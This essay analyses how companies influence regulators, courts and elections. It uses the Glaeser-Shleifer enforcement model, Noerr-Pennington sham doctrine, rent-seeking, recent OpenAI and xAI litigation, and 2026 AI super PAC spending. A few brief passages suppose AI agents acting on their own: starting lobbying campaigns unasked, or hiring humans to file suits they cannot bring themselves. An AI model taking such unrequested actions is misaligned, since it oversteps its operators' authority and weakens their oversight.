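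In *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) still thinks that "inequality of weapons" between litigants drove the rise of regulation in the United States. But he doubts that regulators are generally less corruptible than judges, and he accepts that industries might capture regulators much more, because judges have no long-term relationships with the firms before them. The economist George Stigler had made capture central to his account of regulation decades earlier. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in the journal *Public Choice*, goes further, arguing that neither courts nor regulators are preferable as a category. It holds that the merits of a particular institution depend on how it works, such as whether it is centralised and whether anyone can contest its decisions.

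That seems right, and it is compatible with the model's arithmetic, which requires only a value of X for each institution. But it undermines the general preference for regulators, for which the evidence is thin anyway. If regulation replaces litigation where courts fail, we would expect more regulation where there is less litigation. Klick and Eric Helland compared state regulation of American insurance with class actions over the same kinds of conduct and found no sign of this pattern.

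The history also doesn't fit the model neatly. Glaeser and Shleifer treat the courts' move from strict liability to negligence, which they date to the 1870s, as an efficient response to larger firms, because negligence needs a smaller fine. But they also cite the historian Morton Horwitz, who associates negligence with pro-business judges trying to shield companies from lawsuits. On his account, the change resulted from the influence it supposedly guarded against. They also admit that the reforms came years and possibly decades after the growth in scale that was meant to justify them.

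Another objection is that the firm in the original model never bargains with the enforcer. Glaeser and Shleifer say the model describes intimidation and legal tactics better than bribery. The omission matters because an official who bargains will ask for more when the fine is larger. For example, a judge in a negligence case might be willing to give way for 15, and settle with the firm halfway between that and the fine. A fine of 100 then leads to a bribe of 57.5, which is too little to deter the firm because the expected cost of carelessness is below 6. A fine of 200 leads to a bribe of 107.5, and the expected cost of 10.75 is just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. So when a corrupt judge can bargain for a large enough bribe, raising the fine can improve conduct, even though the judge keeps the money. *The Injustice of Inequality* includes bribes, but their price depends on the power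 of the litigants and the integrity of the judge, so it doesn't show what happens when the official can ask for a share of the fine.

The published version, Glaeser and Shleifer's *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2003), adds a combination of litigation and regulation to the options. It also says only that private litigation "may be" more vulnerable to subversion, while the working paper's abstract was more definite. The earlier example can be used to show why a combination could help. If X is 17, regulation alone imposes an expected cost of at most 8.5 on a careless firm, and negligence alone at most 1.7. Neither is enough to cover the cost of the precaution, but their sum, 10.2, is. This assumes that the firm must defeat the inspector and the court separately, and at X = 15 even the combination fails.

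A last limitation is that Glaeser and Shleifer mostly treat X, the cost of defeating the enforcer, as fixed. They acknowledge that laws and regulations can raise it, but pressure on enforcers can presumably lower it too. If a campaign drives out one inspector, his successor may be more cautious, and the next company then spends less to defeat him. The model counts the first company's spending as a cost to society, but it has no term for an inspectorate that stays weaker afterwards.

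### What AI might do to the price

None of these works discusses AI, so applying the model to it is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret a downward shift in K(A) as an improvement in the technology for subverting justice, and several forms of pressure they list consist largely of research, writing and persuasion. An AI agent could search an official's record for embarrassing material, draft complaints to his superiors, or produce enough motions to delay a case. It would do less to make campaign contributions cheaper, because the expense there is the money itself.

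For the firm with S = 10, negligence and regulation both work when X is 150. If AI made pressure cheap enough to halve X to 75, only regulation would work. If X fell by 90%, to 15, nothing would. A smaller firm, with S = 1, faces a minimum fine of 20 under strict liability, so it would not spend 150 or even 50 to fight it, but it could gain by spending 15. Cheaper pressure might therefore reduce the advantage of large companies while giving more firms a reason to pressure the courts.

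Enforcers can use the same tools. If an agency uses AI to read and answer filings, a flood of them burdens it less, so the company has to spend more to impose the same cost A, and K rises again. AI could also improve detection. If better monitoring raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, the minimum regulatory fine would fall from 20 to 12.5, and regulation would work even with X at 15. The net effect depends on who adopts the tools faster and uses them better. There is some reason to expect companies to move first, because they can buy the tools as soon as they pay for themselves, while an inspectorate needs a budget and often a procurement process. This is only a guess, and the opposite could easily happen where the regulator is rich and the firms are small.

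Under the model, plans to restrain AI through damages look less promising. Strict liability needs a fine of SC/(P1 − P2), which becomes enormous when accidents are rare. If the precaution in the example reduced the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, the minimum fine would be 20,000, or two thousand times the cost of the precaution. Almost any amount of pressure on the enforcer would cost less than that. A regulator who could spot the missing precaution half the time would need a fine of only 20, but p, the chance of spotting it, may be low for AI. An inspector can check whether a developer ran a required safety test, but would find it much harder to know whether the test would have revealed the problem.

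The same reasoning applies to the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, which rely on damages to keep their AI managers careful. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that liability is the first regime to fail as a company grows. An AI-run company that can copy its workers might grow quickly. The size limits that Arbel and colleagues mention would curb the companies' economic power and also keep them small enough for damages to work.

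Much of the pressure that AI would make cheaper is lawful. Glaeser and Shleifer say the exact mechanism doesn't matter for their purposes, and they use the same function, K(A), for attacks on a judge's character and for tactical delays. But the mechanism matters to a company deciding how to apply pressure. Someone who bribes or threatens an official risks prosecution, whereas a company that files its tenth appeal usually risks little more than its lawyers' fees.

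## Why lawful lobbying and lawsuits carry no penalty

American law protects most efforts to change a rule or win a ruling, even when the motive is to ruin a competitor. The protection goes back to *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, does not stop companies from campaigning together for laws that will hurt a rival.

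### The railroads' campaign

Railroads had almost no competition for heavy long-distance freight until trucks began to take it from them. Twenty-four eastern railroads and an association of their presidents hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign for truck weight limits, taxes on heavy trucks, and stricter enforcement against overloaded ones. Byoir prepared much of the publicity and the railroads paid for it, but it appeared to come spontaneously from independent people and civic groups. When the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, the truckers blamed the campaign.

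Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued. The trial judge found that the railroads had acted only to destroy the truckers as competitors, and had deceived officials by hiding behind other groups. He awarded the trade association substantial damages and barred the railroads from practically all publicity against trucking. But he gave the individual truckers only nominal damages, although both sides agreed that the truckers had lost business because of the veto. In his view, antitrust law did not compensate anyone for the effects of a valid government decision.

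The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that legislators can represent people only if people are free to tell them what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Petitioning means asking a legislature, agency or court for action, whether by lobbying, publicity or lawsuit. Black wrote that a selfish motive made no difference, because people often seek laws that will help them and hurt their competitors, and they supply much of the information that governments need.

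Black also accepted that using front groups, as the truckers had done too, fell far short of ordinary ethical standards, but he thought the Sherman Act governed business, not politics. The campaign had also damaged the truckers' standing with their customers, which he treated as an incidental effect of trying to influence legislation.

### Lawsuits and the sham exception

The "Pennington" in the Noerr-Pennington doctrine comes from a second case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered trucking companies that had allegedly worked together to oppose their rivals' applications for operating rights through agency hearings, rehearings and appeals. The Court agreed that the right to petition covers agencies and courts. But according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's summary of the decision,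 that right does not necessarily protect companies that act together to deny others free access to the same agencies and courts.

Black had already allowed for an exception in *Noerr*. A campaign might be a "mere sham" if it only pretended to seek government action and in fact interfered directly with a competitor's business. Lower courts disagreed for years about what this meant, until the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993) defined a sham lawsuit in two parts:

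- The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
- The suit must also conceal an attempt to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, as opposed to the result of that process.

A court may look at the motive only after it has found the suit baseless.

The case concerned a resort hotel in Palm Springs that rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. Columbia and seven other film studios sued for copyright infringement. The studios also licensed films to hotels through a cable system, so the hotel was competing with them. The hotel replied that the suit was a sham. The studios lost the copyright case, but the U.S. Supreme Court still held that they were immune, because courts elsewhere had ruled the other way on similar facts and a reasonable copyright owner could have hoped to win. The hotel therefore had no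 right to collect evidence on whether the studios cared about winning.

This rule leaves a lot of room for lawsuits meant to exhaust a competitor. Imagine a company that spends $500,000 suing a small competitor, with a 30% chance of winning $100,000. Its expected award is $30,000, so the suit makes financial sense only if it exhausts the competitor. But a 30% chance is probably realistic enough to make the company immune. Justice Stevens agreed that the studios should win, but he objected to a definition under which any chance of success, however insignificant, might make a lawsuit reasonable.

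*Noerr* and these later cases interpret antitrust law, although lower courts have applied similar reasoning to other civil claims. Under these rulings, a company can usually seek a harmful rule, even for a bad reason, without owing its victims anything, but some of what it does in the campaign may still be illegal.

### Nobody sells a rule

A factory that wants a filter for its waste water has to pay a price the seller will accept, but a weaker rule on waste water has no seller. Nobody owns the rule, so nobody can hold out for a better offer or collect compensation when it is weakened. The factory pays its lobbyists for their time, and their fee is unrelated to what the rule was worth to people downstream.

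Suppose that repealing the rule would save the factory $1 million a year for five years, and that a lobbying campaign costs $600,000 and has an even chance of success. The expected saving is $2.5 million, so the campaign is worth $1.9 million to the factory. Suppose also that 200,000 people live downstream and that dirty water would cost each of them $10 a year. Over five years they would lose $10 million, twice what the factory would save. If they owned the rule jointly and could sell it, they would want at least $10 million, the factory would offer at most $5 million, and the rule would stay. As things are, the factory has no reason to consider their loss.

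The residents could fight back, but each of them stands to lose only $50. Going to a hearing costs most people more than that in lost time, and one more person in the room hardly changes the odds. Suing afterwards is difficult too. American federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own, which excludes residents who merely think the repeal was a mistake. Someone with a poisoned well has such an injury, but still has to show that the factory broke the law, and the repeal may have made the dumping lawful. (Older law, such as the law of nuisance, sometimes still helps.)

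The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, so a company can sometimes claim compensation when a new rule deprives it of something it owns. The public has no matching claim when it loses a rule that protected it.

The economist Gordon Tullock described another cost in 1967. People spend resources to win or prevent tariffs and monopolies, and those resources produce nothing. Economists had tended to treat the extra profit from a tariff or monopoly as a transfer, which makes customers poorer and producers richer by the same amount. Anne Krueger later used the term rent-seeking for spending to obtain a favourable rule or privilege without producing anything of value.

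Tullock went on to model the fight as a kind of lottery. If one side spends x and its opponent spends y on a prize worth V, the side that spends x wins with probability

x / (x + y)

Each side keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If the prize is worth V, two equal sides each spend V/4. If the railroads and the truckers were fighting over a rule worth $4 million, each would spend $1 million, and together they would spend half the value of the prize. With n equal contestants, total spending is V × (n − 1)/n, or 90% of the prize when there are ten.

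In the model, if AI halves the cost of every brief, study and letter for both sides, they produce twice as many, spend the same amount of money as before, and have the same chances of winning. Officials then have twice as much to read. If only one side has the cheaper tools, its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds.

But the harm can be large even when spending is low. If the residents downstream spend nothing, the factory can win Tullock's lottery with a single dollar. That wastes almost nothing, but the residents still lose $10 million.

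### What does have a price

Some ways of influencing institutions do carry penalties. Bribing an official and lying under oath are crimes, and fraud can lead to prosecution or damages. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges punish frivolous filings, and a person who maliciously brings a groundless suit may be sued in return. Deception also has less protection in court than in politics. In *Noerr*, Justice Black concluded that antitrust law did not cover a misleading publicity campaign, but the Court said in *California Motor Transport* that misrepresentations condoned in politics are not immune in adjudication.

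These penalties depend on the method a company uses. Bribing a legislator is a crime even if the resulting law is an improvement, but a company that obtains a terrible law through accurate, well-presented arguments faces no penalty.

Share prices come closer to pricing the rule itself. Investors pay less for a company whose profits depend on a favourable rule if they think the next legislature may repeal that rule. They may also worry that aggressive lobbying will provoke stricter regulation. This political risk can make managers cautious, but the share price reflects only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If investors learn that the factory is about to get the waste-water rule repealed, its shares will probably rise, however much the residents downstream lose. In principle, an impact measure could count the same repeal as a side effect.

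### Why one might want it this way

If people were punished for trying to change the law, no one could correct its mistakes. The truckers lost in the Supreme Court, but after they sued, Pennsylvania's legislature passed another bill to raise weight limits, and this time the governor signed it. The truckers could win this change because they were as free to lobby as the railroads were. The American regulators that Glaeser and Shleifer describe also exist partly because people campaigned against existing law.

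Penalising only harmful campaigns would require officials to decide which changes to the law are harmful. Legislatures exist largely to argue about that question, and officials who could fine people for seeking the wrong changes would be tempted to fine their critics. Punishing selfish motives would not help much either. Most people who petition want something for themselves, and Stevens remarked that we can presume every litigant means to harm the opponent.

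This seems to be a good argument against penalising people for what they ask for, but a weaker one against penalising them for how they ask. Letters from civic groups help a legislator learn what the public thinks, but not if a railroad wrote them. *Noerr* doesn't prevent a legislature from dealing with this directly. Congress had already required some paid lobbyists to disclose who was paying them, and the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1954. Disclosure makes it harder for people to pretend to be someone else while leaving them free to argue.

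The argument is also less clear when an AI agent lobbies without being asked. Black defended petitioning as a way for people to make their wishes known, and an agent that starts a campaign on its own isn't conveying any person's wishes. But he valued the information petitioners supply, and an accurate study of truck damage is useful to a legislator whoever wrote it. An operator who discovered the campaign could also adopt it, making it the operator's petition, with the usual protection.

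### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a campaign of attacks, including a fake takeover bid, and asked the court to order him to stop. It then sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to organisations outside the case, including at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

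Some of these organisations were very small. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston learned of the subpoena when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Encode, another AI safety nonprofit, had three full-time staff. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said he received two subpoenas, one for the organisation and one for him personally.

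The recipients say that OpenAI wanted to intimidate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that they say OpenAI demanded private communications about SB 53, a California AI bill they supported, and information about their funders. The San Francisco Foundation said its subpoena came after it led a petition to California's attorney general. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news of the subpoena. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he suggests that making an organisation uninsurable is another way to restrict what it can say.

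OpenAI describes the subpoenas as ordinary evidence-gathering. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary says in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the aim is transparency about who funds the groups and whether those funders own stakes in competitors.

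No court seems to have decided which account is right. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Calvin as saying that he sent OpenAI an objection and got no reply, and that a magistrate judge had criticised the company's conduct in gathering evidence. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and Meta's possible involvement in it. That order did not settle whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper. The main case reached a jury trial on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

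The sham test probably would not cover these subpoenas even if the nonprofits are right about the motive. It applies only to baseless lawsuits, and a case that goes to a jury is unlikely to be baseless. The nonprofits also criticise OpenAI rather than compete with it, so an antitrust claim would fit them badly. Their more natural remedy is to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. Federal rules require parties to avoid unduly burdening the people they subpoena, and a demand about Musk's funding is easier to connect with the case than a demand about SB 53. But an organisation with three employees has to spend money or time on asking the judge, whatever the motive for the subpoena.

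### xAI's challenges to state laws

On 29 December 2025, Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that took effect three days later. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to build their systems. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argues that this requirement violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

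In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief, according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* gives 15 July as the date for California's response. A week later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society organisations supported the state in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). As of those July filings, the law remained in force and the appeal was undecided.

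In April 2026, xAI also sued Colorado over a broader law, SB 24-205. The law requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over state's new AI law* (2026) lists employment, housing, education and health care among the decisions it covers. xAI says the law would force it to alter its AI model, Grok, to reflect the state's views on diversity, and that a patchwork of state rules hampers innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026).

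The US Justice Department then asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law itself compels discrimination, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado's attorney general did not concede this, but he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because state legislators might replace the law before it took effect.

By late April 2026, a magistrate judge had agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that under the order, developers face no investigation or penalty for violations up to 14 days after the court decides whether to suspend the law. HR Dive (2026) adds that xAI would file its next motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or legislation.

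The order reduced the chance of a penalty in the deterrence condition to zero for that period, although no court had found anything wrong with the law. Glaeser and Shleifer count delay as a form of subversion, but calling this delay subversion would be a stretch, because the state also asked for the pause and had a sensible reason not to enforce a law it might soon replace.

Neither suit looks like a sham. Bernal ruled that the company had not shown it would probably win, but a suit can fall short of that standard and still have a realistic chance. The Justice Department's support for the Colorado suit makes it even harder to argue that no reasonable litigant could expect success. xAI also appears to want the result it is asking for, whereas the sham exception concerns people who use the legal process itself as a weapon.

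Unlike the factory's campaign, an xAI suit that gets a disclosure law struck down also benefits every other developer, though xAI alone pays its lawyers. A company has less reason to try to change a rule when it pays the whole cost and shares the gain with its competitors, which may be why the railroads campaigned as a group.

People at OpenAI and xAI presumably made these decisions. Nothing in the accounts of the cases suggests that an AI agent chose to sue or send a subpoena, so the cases are evidence about operators rather than AI agents.

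### When drafting becomes cheap

The cost of suing limits which lawsuits people bring. A claim with a 5% chance of winning $100,000 is worth $5,000 on average, so it is not worth paying a lawyer $20,000 to bring it. If an AI system can draft the papers for $500, the claim is worth bringing. The defendant may still have to spend $15,000 to get it dismissed, and might prefer to pay the plaintiff $10,000 to settle. A plaintiff could therefore profit even from a claim that had no chance of winning.

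But lawyers' fees also kept people from pursuing good claims. A 60% chance of recovering $15,000 is worth $9,000 on average, so no one would pay a lawyer $20,000 to pursue it. Cheap drafting helps people with such claims. In the Gilded Age, injured workers often lost to companies with better lawyers, and a tool that made such contests more equal would be welcome.

There is plenty of evidence that people without lawyers use AI to write court papers, some of it from cases in which they were caught. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, such as citations to cases that don't exist. By the end of 2025 it had several hundred entries, many involving people who represented themselves. Lawyers make the same mistake. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on cases ChatGPT had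 made up.

The database can't show whether AI has caused more lawsuits, because it includes only errors that a court noticed. A better test would compare the number of suits by people without lawyers, and the share of those suits that judges dismissed early, before and after AI tools became common. If both rose, that would suggest AI was bringing in weak claims. If only the number of suits rose, more people with reasonable claims were probably getting to court.

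Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, but judges tend to treat them leniently, and a fine does little to deter someone who cannot pay it. Invented citations may be a temporary problem, since better systems make fewer of them. AI could have a more lasting effect on claims that are weak but arguable. The film studios kept their immunity because other courts had agreed with them on an unsettled question. An AI system that can search every published decision will find more such disagreements between courts, and each one makes it harder to call a lawsuit baseless. Fifty arguable suits against the same small competitor might all be immune, even if the plaintiff would never have paid people to write them.

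### AI agents as users and makers of law

Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers" of law, using contracts and courts to get things done. He describes a startup whose founder has AI agents do the market research, design the product and prepare the investor pitch. If a supplier fails to deliver data that the research agent has bought, the agent might try to sue for a refund. At present it can't, because AI agents are not legal persons and have no standing. Kolt notes that the agent could possibly get around this by hiring a human through one of several websites that already offer people's services to AI agents.

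A human or a company must bring the case, which is a useful safeguard for now because the judge can punish them if the filing is frivolous. It will work less well if the person is a stranger who is paid $50 to sign and has no idea what the case is about.

Kolt also expects agents to help produce legal doctrine. Some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. He worries that most agents will be built on a few models, creating a "legal monoculture" in which the same biases and mistakes appear in legislation, judgments and enforcement at once. In litigation, if a company's agent and a judge's AI research assistant run on the same model, the company could test thousands of arguments on its own copy and file the one the model rates most persuasive. This scenario is an inference from Kolt's argument, and it would matter much less where judges check the reasoning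 themselves.

Kolt's discussion of enforcement supports the case for keeping petitioning free from penalties. AI agents might one day detect and punish even the smallest violations. He fears that people who wanted to challenge a law could then be punished before they could argue their case in court, which would make bad laws harder to reform.

One answer to many of these worries is to design AI agents to obey the law, which Kolt calls legal alignment. Ideally, an agent would treat legal rules as standards for its own conduct and follow them even when nobody was checking. That would rule out bribery, perjury and invented evidence, but it would do little about lawful lobbying or lawsuits. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. The factory's agent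 could follow that instruction fully and still spend $600,000 to get the waste-water rule repealed.

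## AI companies' spending in the 2026 US elections

Companies that want different rules can lobby legislators or try to change who gets elected. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). This spending is lawful, as lobbying is, and much of it went to two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

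Leading the Future, a political spending network, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to *Leading the Future* by the tracker Citation Needed. A second network, Public First, launched a few months later to oppose it. By the end of September 2026, Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

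Donors chose how much to give, and strategists chose the races. No AI agent is known to have had a part in either decision.

### What each network wanted from Congress

The main dispute was whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that replaces state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Anthropic had opposed attempts to preempt state laws before it donated to Public First, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

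The case for a single national rulebook is reasonable, since describing the same safety test on fifty different forms is extra work for developers that makes nobody safer. But a national rule can set either the most that states may require (a ceiling) or the least (a floor). Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, and one state requires it within 10. A federal ceiling would override the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and override only weaker state rules. Congress could therefore pass an AI safety law that leaves developers in some states with fewer duties than before.

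After the election, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. Blocking bills would get his network only part of what it wants, because it would prevent strict federal rules but leave state laws in force until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Public First can protect those state laws just by helping to block a preemption bill, although it too would need 60 votes to pass stricter federal rules.

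### What they spent and who won

Within days of the vote, NDTV Profit carried a report that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed had won.

Later filings with the Federal Election Commission show much lower figures because they cover only independent expenditures, which are money spent, without coordination, on urging voters to support or reject a particular federal candidate. As of 22 November, Citation Needed counted $37.3 million in independent expenditures from Leading the Future's network, across 50 races. On 1 December, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* listed $18.5 million for Public First's Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* listed $7.9 million for its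 Republican arm.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, early reports | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Independent expenditures, later filings | $37.3m | $26.4m (two party arms) |
| Winners among candidates backed, early count | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2m against | About $15m for |

The larger totals probably include staff, general advertising about AI, and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, whose run for governor of Florida wouldn't appear in a count of federal races. Its Democratic arm had paid out $23.1 million by mid-October but had reported only $18.8 million in independent expenditures by December, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

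Adding up the committees' spending can also count the same dollar twice. The network's main committee had paid out $52 million by 14 October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, as Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* points out. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, could still change the totals.

Some of the money is also hard to trace from the filings. About 80% of what Public First's two party arms had raised by 30 September came from its nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* notes that Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, but that only Public First's was passing money to super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts must not pay for elections. That condition may matter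 less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's research lets the nonprofit spend more of its other money on campaigns.

Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint that accuses two of Leading the Future's arms of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, which was 42% of their spending on primaries. That implies that Public First spent closer to $13 million than the $15 million in other reports. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration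 authorities, although he said he had left because of that work. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In South Carolina, the network backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. Early reports put its spending on her at $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million. About half came from a new super PAC that spent on no other candidate, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

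The election results do not establish that AI money is now a burden to a candidate, because Republicans did badly nationally. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes strong headwinds that helped Democrats win even in Texas and South Carolina. Without the advertising, Graham might have lost by more or by less.

### Why a win rate doesn't measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, had the same success rate in 2024. Its spending reached $100,000 in 61 races, and its side won 52 of them. Politicians came to fear Fairshake, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

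Most of the difference lies in which races the money went to. If a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, 38 of them will win on average even if the support achieves nothing. Fairshake had helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. (Some of the rest may still have mattered, because a seat that is safe in November can have a close primary.)

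A low win rate is no better a measure of effectiveness than a high one. Elon Musk gave $486 million, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. Musk backed Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, whereas Leading the Future backed many incumbents from both parties, so its win rate being 17 times as high as Musk's doesn't mean it was 17 times as effective.

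Money for a candidate who would have won anyway can still buy access. A new senator may take a donor's call, and a few sympathetic senators can delay a bill or get part of it removed. But candidates do not reliably side with the donors who supported them. Donalds ended up supporting state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, who received more than $1.1 million in support from the network, called for federal "guardrails" after he won.

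Influence can also work through fear, and then it may leave no trace in the spending. Consider a legislator who is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. Let B be the value she places on sponsoring it, V the value she places on keeping her seat, q the probability that a network attacks her if she sponsors it, and d the amount by which an attack would lower her chance of re-election. She sponsors the bill only if

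B > q × d × V

Suppose B is 1, V is 100, and an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. She drops the bill if she thinks an attack is more than 5% likely. If fifty legislators in her position think it is 10% likely, they all drop their bills without the network spending anything, and none of them appears in a count of wins and losses.

Spending $8 million to defeat one candidate could then be worth far more than the seat, because it raises everyone else's estimate of q. The network also ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Glaeser and Shleifer compared a firm's capacity for pressure to armaments, and this money is similar because it can worry legislators even while unspent.

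Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours tougher AI rules, said in February that members of both parties feared a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accusing Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers. Both Calidas and Haworth oppose Leading the Future, and legislators who fear it may still vote for tougher AI rules.

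The election may also have weakened the threat. If voters now dislike candidates whom the AI industry supports, an attack from the industry does less damage, and d falls. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. A rival network that promises to defend the sponsor should also reduce d, but Bores received more support than his attackers spent against him and still lost.

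### What would show an effect on votes or bills

The members who won in November take office in January 2027, so they have no votes to examine yet. Once they do, comparing the members a network backed with other members will not alone show whether the backing influenced their votes, because networks choose people who already agree with them. For example, Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Public First may have encouraged her interest in AI risk, or it may have backed her because she was already interested.

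A better comparison would follow the same legislators over time. Suppose 50% of the members Leading the Future backed had favoured a federal ceiling before the spending, and 70% voted for one afterwards. Suppose also that support rose from 50% to 55% among similar members it did not back. The spending might then explain 15 of the 20 percentage points. This would not be conclusive, because the network could have picked members who were already changing their minds.

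To detect whether the spending intimidated other legislators, researchers would need to study those on whom the networks spent nothing. If members who feared a primary challenge withdrew from AI bills after Bores's defeat, and members with secure seats did not, that would be fairly good evidence that his defeat had frightened the vulnerable members. The public's growing dislike of AI should have affected both groups, so comparing them helps separate its effect from that of the defeat.

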